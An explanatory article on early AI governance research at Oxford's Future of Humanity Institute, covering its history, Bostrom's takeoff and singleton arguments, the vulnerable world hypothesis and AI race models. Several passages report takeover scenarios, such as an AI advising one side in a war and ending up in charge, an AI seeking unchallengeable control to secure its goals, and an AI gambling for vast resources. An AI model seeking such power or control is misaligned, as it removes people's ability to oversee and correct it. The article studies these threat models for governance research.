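# Early AI governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its assumption of superintelligence

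## The institute, its researchers and the terms they used

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Between 2014 and about 2020, its members wrote some of the first academic work on AI governance, a term for both the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence and the study of them. Much of this work concerned a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human. The researchers assumed, or at least took seriously the possibility, that such a machine might arrive quickly, through AI improving AI, and might give a single company or state control of the world.

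### From a book chapter to a research centre

FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and in those years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving members, traces its shift towards AI to 2009 in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Bostrom was then writing a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). While he was writing it, the institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also produced a short mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

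The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study from the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, reports that *Superintelligence* sold more than 250,000 copies. Universities write such documents to claim credit, but the grants of the following years also suggest that the book had a large effect. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks. A Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre followed in 2016. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

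Some of this growth was in governance research. According to Sandberg, FHI's members had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to get developers to use it. In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the causes of war and peace, came to Oxford to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. GovAI also lists a Yale research group started in 2016 as one of its forerunners.

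The centre was small, with five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, according to its annual report (GovAI, 2018). Earlier that year, in the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked Dafoe why interest in the subject was growing so fast. He said it came directly out of concern about very powerful AI and lagged interest in AI safety by about two years, probably because AI researchers had seen the problem before social scientists and politicians did. He credited much of the public awareness to *Superintelligence* and to AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat leading players of the board game Go.

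Several colleagues of Bostrom and Dafoe wrote documents that researchers still cite. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, first came to FHI as a volunteer doing basic office work and later wrote with both men about public policy for superintelligence. Miles Brundage, a research fellow from 2016 to 2018, was the first author of a report on the malicious use of AI. Ben Garfinkel worked on international security and later became the head of GovAI. Jade Leung managed projects at the centre and spoke on AI regulation. She also co-wrote the windfall clause proposal, whose first author was Cullen O'Keefe. It called for firms to commit in advance to share a set part of their profits if those profits became extremely large.

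The table below also includes two papers by Bostrom, one on openness in AI research and one on dangerous technologies in general, and a long report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. The dates need some care, because FHI's authors often circulated a text for years before a journal or publisher printed it. For example, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn circulated a first version of their public policy paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, in 2016 and published the same argument four years later under a different title.

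| Date | Document | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013; in a journal 2016 | *Racing to the Precipice* | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A model of rival AI teams that can trade safety for speed |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | How superintelligence might arise, and how anyone could control it |
| 2016; revised 2018; in print 2020 | *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* | Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | Properties that policy should have in a transition to superintelligence |
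| 2017 | *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* | Bostrom | What follows if developers share their research, or keep it secret |
| Draft July 2017; version 1.0 August 2018 | *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* | Dafoe | A map of open questions for the new field |
| 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Brundage and colleagues | Digital, physical and political threats from people who misuse AI |
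| Manuscript 2018; published 2019 | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | Bostrom | Whether some future technology would devastate civilization by default |
| 2019 | *Reframing Superintelligence* | Drexler | Advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent |
| 2020 | *The Windfall Clause* | O'Keefe and colleagues | How firms could commit to sharing extreme profits |

### Departure and closure

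GovAI left Oxford in 2021, in June according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Sandberg writes that the centre left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty's administration. A more immediate cause was that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at Google's DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's status at Oxford depended on his appointment. The two explanations are compatible, but only the DeepMind post accounts for the timing. The centre became an independent non-profit, with Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president.

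FHI lasted three more years. Its closing statement describes growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. It dates the start of a freeze on fundraising and hiring to 2020, the decision not to renew the remaining contracts to late 2023, and the closure to 16 April 2024. Sandberg adds that the limits on hiring left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. He also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Both accounts come from FHI's side of the dispute, and Sandberg warns that his is biased and incomplete. Neither account gives the Faculty's reasons for the freeze, so the dates are more reliable than the explanation.

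### Superintelligence, takeoff and transformative AI

Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at all important cognitive tasks. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) adds to this definition the capacity to bring about revolutionary advances in technology and the economy, much faster than present-day civilization does. AI could meet the first part of the definition without meeting the second, because a machine that outthinks every human scientist might still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn openly assume that superintelligence will arrive this century. They make no real case for this assumption and invite doubters to read the paper as an intellectual exercise.

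In their scenario, cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including research, and early versions of superintelligence may quickly build better ones. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability because each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. The idea is much older than FHI. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Bostrom and others date to 1965. He held a post at Trinity College, Oxford, when he wrote it. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design still better machines. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far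 behind.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's book quotes this condition along with Good's argument, in an extract on the e-book service Bookmate. FHI's work on AI safety is largely about that condition. Good's two steps give a reason to expect each improvement to lead to more, but they don't estimate how fast the explosion would go or how long it would last.

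Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow, or sometimes "hard" or "soft", depending on how long it takes. A person can expect superintelligence without expecting a fast takeoff. Bostrom and colleagues cite surveys in which AI researchers estimated a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. Governments would have time to pass laws and revise them during a thirty-year takeoff, but would have to rely on existing rules if it took only a few weeks.

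Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, rather than just one, such as playing Go. A takeoff begins around AGI and ends with superintelligence. People use the term AGI loosely, so they may disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

Transformative AI is a different kind of term because it is defined by AI's effects on the world, whatever sort of AI causes them. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes capabilities that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power. Such AI need not be general. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe suggested that the AI of 2018, given more sensors, data and computing power, might reveal the positions of most submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A system with only that skill could upset the balance between nuclear powers.

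Dafoe's agenda includes two standards for how radical a change must be to count as transformative. One is a transformation comparable to the nuclear revolution "or even the industrial revolution". The other, quoted from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, is stricter and requires a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy but left most people's daily work much as it was, while industrialization changed how nearly everyone lived. A forecast of transformative AI by some date therefore means little unless the forecaster says which standard applies.

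### Three assumptions that are easy to run together

In the most dramatic scenario, AI progress accelerates explosively, the leading project pulls away from its rivals, and that project ends up running the world. These are three separate predictions, and each could be wrong while the others were right.

The claim that progress will be explosive is about how fast AI improves. The claim that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage means that its lead over rivals will become large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. The last claim is about the political result, a singleton, which is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain after advanced AI has arrived.

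An intelligence explosion would not necessarily give anyone a decisive advantage. Three laboratories might reach the explosive stage within days of one another, or a thief might copy the leader's system. A decisive advantage could also arise without an explosion, if AI improved steadily over decades and one country, with more money and more computers, drew further ahead each year until no coalition could resist it. If that country chose not to use its advantage, there would be no singleton. A singleton could also form without a conqueror. Governments could create one by treaty, and a democratic world government strong enough to stay in power would fit the definition.

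Writers outside FHI did not always keep these possibilities apart. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, a book excerpt, the historian Michael Bess (2020) sorts experts' visions of the future into six nested questions. He first asks whether takeoff will be hard or soft and then, "if the takeoff is soft", whether a global hegemon will emerge. He asks no matching question about a hard takeoff. Read literally, the list assumes that a fast enough intelligence explosion determines who rules, an assumption that the example of the three laboratories puts in doubt.

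FHI's documents rely on the three claims to different degrees. Dafoe's agenda lists rapid and broad progress as a question for research. Its four sources of catastrophic risk include war between great powers and the slow erosion of values under competition, both of which require that several powers remain.

The claim about control is also ambiguous, since it can be a forecast that one agency will end up in charge or a recommendation that one should. A person who finds the forecast likely may think it the worst thing that could happen. In the policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues make a guarded version of the recommendation. They suggest that, where global coordination might fail catastrophically, the world could have reason to prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, for use "if necessary" to stabilize the situation. Somebody could accept that advice while thinking an intelligence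 explosion improbable, because the case for the advice depends on how bad the failure would be and whether anyone could trust the actor who held the power to prevent it.

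## The case for assuming an intelligence explosion, a decisive lead and a singleton

Bostrom gave reasons for each of the three predictions and linked them in *Superintelligence*. He thought AI would probably improve quickly once it reached roughly human level. Quick improvement would make the leading project likely to gain a decisive advantage, and that project would then have the means, and often a motive, to stop anyone else from catching up. But he was writing about singletons long before the book, and some of his arguments for one don't involve AI.

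### How fast a machine could improve

In the book's fourth chapter, Bostrom asks how long it would take to go from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, a transition he calls the takeoff. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, summarizes the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

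His argument starts from a relation between effort and difficulty:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further gain requires. The rate at which the system's intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Grace notes that this relation is true by definition, so it can't show that an explosion will happen. Any forecast has to come from claims about how O and R will change.

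Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for many ways of raising intelligence without AI. Better nutrition and public health bring steeply diminishing returns, and genetic enhancement is slow because the children must first grow up. Organizations are hard to improve too, since the world puts vast effort into them and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Machines might be much easier to improve. A project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and a program that could read well could learn from the whole internet. If a system lacked only one key insight, finding it would produce a sudden jump in ability.

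A reader commenting on Grace's summary objected that developers would already have used cheap hardware and the internet to reach human level, so these easy gains would be gone by then. The history of language models supports the part about the internet, since developers train them on large amounts of internet text from the start.

Bostrom also expects optimization power to grow, at first because promising results attract money and researchers. Later the machine would do more and more of the work of improving itself. Bostrom's term for the point where its own contribution becomes the main one is the crossover. Grace illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes searching 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives barely sooner. If Google's products supported nearly everything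 its staff did, the same 10 percent gain would make them almost 10 percent more productive, and each improvement would noticeably speed up the next.

### The model with numbers

If a machine past the crossover supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence (O = cI for some constant c), the shape of its growth depends on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance stays constant, the relation becomes dI/dt = (c/R)I. The solution is exponential growth, I = I₀e^(ct/R), where I₀ is the starting level. If c/R is 1 per year, intelligence doubles every 0.69 years, or about eight months, and reaches a thousand times its starting level after 6.9 years.

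If recalcitrance instead falls as the machine gets smarter, with R = k/I for some constant k, then each further gain is half as hard for a machine that is twice as intelligent, and the machine can also apply twice as much effort. These effects multiply, so dI/dt = (c/k)I². The solution is I = I₀/(1 − (c/k)I₀t), whose denominator reaches zero at t = k/(cI₀). With I₀ set to 1 and c/k to 1 per year, this happens after one year. The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit into the year.

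| Time since the start | Intelligence if recalcitrance is constant | Intelligence if recalcitrance falls as k/I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2.1 | 4 |
| 10.5 months | 2.4 | 8 |
| 9 hours before the end of the first year | 2.7 | About 1,000 |
| 3 years | 20 | None, because the formula has broken down |

No real machine could become infinitely intelligent. It would run short of energy, chips or things to discover, so recalcitrance would have to stop falling before the year was out. But the formula might hold for several doublings before that, which could take a machine well past human ability. No agreed unit exists for measuring one machine as "a thousand times" as intelligent as another, so these figures illustrate the shape of the growth and are not a forecast.

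A takeoff can be fast without this sort of runaway growth. If recalcitrance is constant but c/R is 100 per year, ordinary exponential growth raises intelligence a thousandfold in 25 days. A machine can also improve itself without an explosion. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (R = kI), the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. With c/k set to 1 per year, such a machine rises only from level 1 to level 4 in three years, even though it does all its own research.

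Bostrom's argument therefore requires that recalcitrance fall or hold steady around human level, and that it not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence. Grace set out the argument in ten steps and thought the most controversial was an earlier one, the claim that a high ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance before the crossover will either cause explosive growth by itself or mean that the crossover is close. She did not think the argument as a whole succeeded.

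### From a fast takeoff to a decisive lead

Whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how its head start over the nearest rival compares with the length of the takeoff. If the head start is longer, the leader will have superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. If the takeoff is much longer, several projects will go through it at the same time, perhaps with none far ahead of the others.

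Bostrom uses past technology races to estimate how long head starts tend to be. The best-known case is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States, as he notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Spies inside the American project helped the Soviet effort, but he cites a historian's judgment that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. With a four-year head start, a leader could complete a takeoff of a few weeks, or even three years, before its rival began. In a thirty-year takeoff, the rival would begin while the leader still had twenty-six years to go.

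The growth model gives another reason why speed matters. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one a month behind. Under constant recalcitrance, with the numbers used above, the leader is always about 9 percent more intelligent than the follower, so the head start hardly matters. Under falling recalcitrance, the gap keeps widening. Eleven months after the leader starts, it has reached level 12 and the follower level 6. A day before the leader's curve reaches infinity, the leader is at 365 and the follower at about 12. With falling recalcitrance, a one-month head start thus becomes overwhelming, provided that the follower can't steal or copy the leader's work in the meantime.

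Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubted a fast takeoff, still agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He said so in the reading group's discussion of the next chapter, which Katja Grace (2014) opened in *Superintelligence 7*. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. One example he gave was a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources, which might find itself with 90 percent if AI research abruptly became more valuable than almost everything else. He thought the same change wouldn't matter much if it were slow.

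The advantage would have to be enormous, but the participants disagreed about how it might arise. Diego Caleiro argued that power over a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, might be enough, even if the project didn't outproduce the world. He said a project might also steal wealth faster than the world economy grew. Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to succeed in plundering everyone else's.

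People in the same discussion argued over historical examples. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, helped by European diseases and large numbers of local rebels. Some participants took this help as evidence that Spanish technology had not been decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied years later that an AI could find human allies too. He suggested it might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge when the fighting stopped.

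The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent for Bostrom's argument, since the United States held a monopoly for four years and did not take over the world. One participant suggested that it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities at once and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was reeling. Another objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and neither could prove the point. A head start in a powerful technology does not guarantee the ability to beat everyone, so Bostrom's argument works only if superintelligence gives a far greater advantage than the early bombs did. Many people instead expect continuous growth across many projects, with coalitions forming against whoever is ahead. Kokotajlo paraphrases this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

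### Why a leader might take control, and what could hold it back

An actor with a decisive advantage wouldn't have to use it, but in an earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave one reason why it might. He wrote that an agency with a large technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in areas that matter for its security. A government that had just built superintelligence might fear that a more reckless rival would build another within months, and preventing that alone could require a great deal of control over what other countries do.

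An AI could also seek control for unselfish reasons. Sebastian Hagen, another participant in Grace's discussion, argued that almost any aim for the world is easier to achieve for someone who stays in ultimate control. An AI that wanted only to prevent murder and torture, and otherwise left people alone, would still benefit from a position that nobody could challenge.

People and governments also have reasons not to try to rule the world. Bostrom's book discusses risk aversion, and a participant called Larks applied his point to the atomic monopoly. Larks argued that the United States would probably have refused an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, because a reasonably secure country wouldn't gain enough from ruling the world to justify a 50 percent chance of ruin. Some leaders would refuse on moral grounds whatever the odds. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton by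 force could be dangerous if opponents still had significant power.

Larks thought these restraints might not work on a machine. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, so that a million times as much is a million times as good. It would value an even chance of gaining that much at 500,000 times what it already has, and would take the gamble if it had no rules against doing so. A leader's self-restraint might therefore depend on whether people or the AI made the decisions, and on the AI's goals.

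### What Bostrom meant by a singleton, and why he expected one

The concept of a singleton is broader than a world government or an AI dictator, though section headings and summaries often reduce it to one of these. In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition. He said that a singleton did not require a single mind and had more to do with global efficiency. His 2005 paper adds that a singleton could fend off any threat to its supremacy and would effectively control major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land.

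A world dictatorship could have these powers, as could a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible and enforced only a few background rules. Bostrom also counts as a singleton a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders, as long as it produces coordinated behaviour across the world. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems.

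Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and, more recently, international organizations, which he extrapolated to a single order. He added that better surveillance, lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, while encryption could make some kinds harder to create. A catastrophe could also increase support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

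None of this requires an intelligence explosion, and the prediction of a singleton has no date. The historical argument is fairly weak on its own, because going from many nation states to one unchallengeable authority is a much larger step than creating international bodies that their members can ignore or leave. A decisive lead in AI would be a more direct route to a singleton.

### One power or several

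Bostrom favours a singleton, provided it is a good one, mainly because a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems. Arms races are costly even when they don't end in war, and future weapons could make them fatal. Rival groups might also race to colonize space and waste most of the resources there on the race itself, a scenario he takes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Over long periods, competition might favour ways of life that reproduce quickly but contain little of what people value. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolution to produce good outcomes, and suggests that a singleton could change which traits succeed.

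He also argues that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. One state, or even one person, might gain superintelligence and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. That actor might itself become a singleton, so the argument is for setting up a fair singleton before anyone can seize the position. *Superintelligence* addresses the same worry with a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

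The main argument against a singleton is that it could turn out badly and leave people with nowhere else to go. When a country today adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate or learn from countries that do better, and competitors may overtake it. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would lack these protections, although a good one could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. A world authority might also waste a lot on extra layers of bureaucracy.

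He thinks that a singleton, once formed, might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies could prevent internal challenges. This strengthens both sides of the argument, because a singleton could then permanently protect a good order or entrench a bad one. A multipolar world could still correct its mistakes, but only if it survived its own conflicts. The choice depends on which danger is greater, and on whether anyone could tell a good singleton from a bad one before it became impossible to remove.

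### Strong global control without an intelligence explosion

By 2019 Bostrom had developed an argument for very strong global control that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or shades of grey, for mixed and moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

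Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he attributes this difficulty to luck. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. One in a million is nearly 8,000 people in a world of almost eight billion, and deterrence wouldn't stop them.

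Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and states have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

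Besides giving individuals easily made weapons, technology could let states find and destroy each other's nuclear forces. Striking first could then become the safest choice, and fear alone might start a war. The submarine-tracking AI that Dafoe described would be a step in that direction. Millions of people could also cause a disaster through individually harmless actions, for example if the same greenhouse gas emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Finally, an experiment could go wrong in a way nobody had foreseen. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a real-world case in which states or companies might face bad incentives, since the leader might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who would take greater risks.

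He considers four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development would be a catastrophe in itself, though it makes sense to avoid or delay particularly dangerous research. Changing people's motives wouldn't help enough. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so the number of attackers needed for devastation might be one or many thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference in only a small share of cases. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10 percent of a range that covers three to six of them.

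That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Bostrom describes one form this policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones called a "freedom tag", a name he says is intentionally Orwellian. AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene if something looks suspicious. Strong global governance would also be necessary, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could let one of them start a pandemic that killed billions. It would also have to stop states from using destructive technologies against each other.

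Both would have to exist before the danger became obvious, because governments can take decades to negotiate an agreement and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom suggests that countries could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that it might make oppression more likely even while unused.

The governance Bostrom describes is close to a singleton, though more limited. It would have to resolve conflicts that threaten civilization, but it wouldn't have to control taxes, make states cooperate on other matters or be democratic. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he writes, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A decisive strategic advantage would thus be one way to protect a vulnerable world, even if it had nothing to do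 with AI.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and global control because he thinks people already know them, so he gives a reason for such measures without deciding whether they would be worth it overall. He writes that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The risk of tyranny doesn't fall with that probability, because someone could misuse a surveillance system whether or not the urn contains a black ball. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 5 percent likely to be true could reasonably reject the Panopticon and still support tighter controls on the most dangerous kinds of biological research, which Bostrom also recommends.

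### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

Many of the practical conclusions from this work don't depend on all three predictions. For example, some Americans argue that their country must build sufficiently powerful AI before China does, so that the future will reflect American values. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that this argument assumes AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The argument doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, because a country could also gain such an advantage gradually. The table shows which predictions other conclusions depend on.

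| Conclusion | Does it need an intelligence explosion? | Does it need a decisive lead? | Does it need a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should settle the main rules before human-level AI arrives | Yes, or at least a takeoff too fast for new laws | No | No |
| Developers must get the first superintelligence right because nobody will be able to correct it | No, though an explosion makes this more likely | Yes | Yes, as a forecast |
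| A state should build powerful AI before its rivals do | No | Yes, it must at least be possible | No |
| The world should keep several independent powers | No | No, but a decisive lead must be avoidable | No, but a bad one must be a real danger |
| Countries should build strong policing and global governance against dangerous inventions | No | No, though a dominant power could impose them | Something close to one, as a recommendation |
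| Developers should agree early to share the gains from AI | No | No, though the agreement matters more if one actor could take everything | No |

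## The first models of AI races and openness

If the first team to build superintelligence can take control of the world, finishing second may be worth very little. This led FHI's researchers to ask how much safety rival teams would give up to finish first, and whether developers should share their research. Sharing speeds up useful work but also helps rivals catch up.

### A race in which safety costs speed

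Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, addressed the question about safety with a model that has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. The model draws it at random for each team, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely.
- µ is the highest capability a team can have.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
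- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The value of e ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

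A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A weak team usually can't catch a strong one when µ is 10, however many risks it takes, but when µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and teams end up taking no precautions.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would benefit from changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know.

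If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or the maximum of 1 if µ/(en) is higher than 1.

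If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Stronger teams choose more safety because they can do so without falling behind weaker ones.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level below s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

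### A worked case

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, each team chooses s = c/2. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. With public information, the paper's formula for the risk is

(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 = 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12,

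or about 42 percent.

Public information can make a particular race safer or more dangerous. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 when capabilities are private, but only 0.2 when it can see how close its rival is. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, the leader again chooses 0.75 when they are private, but chooses complete safety when it can see that its rival is far behind. In this case, the added danger in close races outweighs, on average, the added safety in uneven ones.

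The same formulas give the risk of disaster for other numbers:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 66.7% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67.2% | 42% |

In the last column, public information is safer than private information, so the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that this exception occurs when both enmity and µ are low. In the model, ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information. They thought ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

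Extra teams make the race more dangerous if information is public or absent. With private information, they can make it safer when µ is high. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. In this version only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. This exception is narrow, and the paper still recommends encouraging teams to merge, building trust, and choosing technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Secrecy might help in some cases, but it could make trust harder to build.

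### Later tests of the result on information

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, built a version with two states in which a higher score only improves the odds. A state that leads by d in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. If one state drops all its precautions while an equally capable rival keeps all of its own, d is 1, and it wins 73 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99.8 percent if m is 6.

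In the new model, as in the older one, states that know nothing are at least as safe as states that know only their own capability. But public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private information becomes safer at m = 6. When luck matters a lot, a state with a close rival gains less by cutting safety, while a state that is far ahead still has good reason to relax. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, whatever the states know.

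They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate public information might have prevented some of this build-up. Public information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a close rival's progress and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. These cases fit the model, but they mostly show states spending more and moving faster, not how much accident risk those states accepted.

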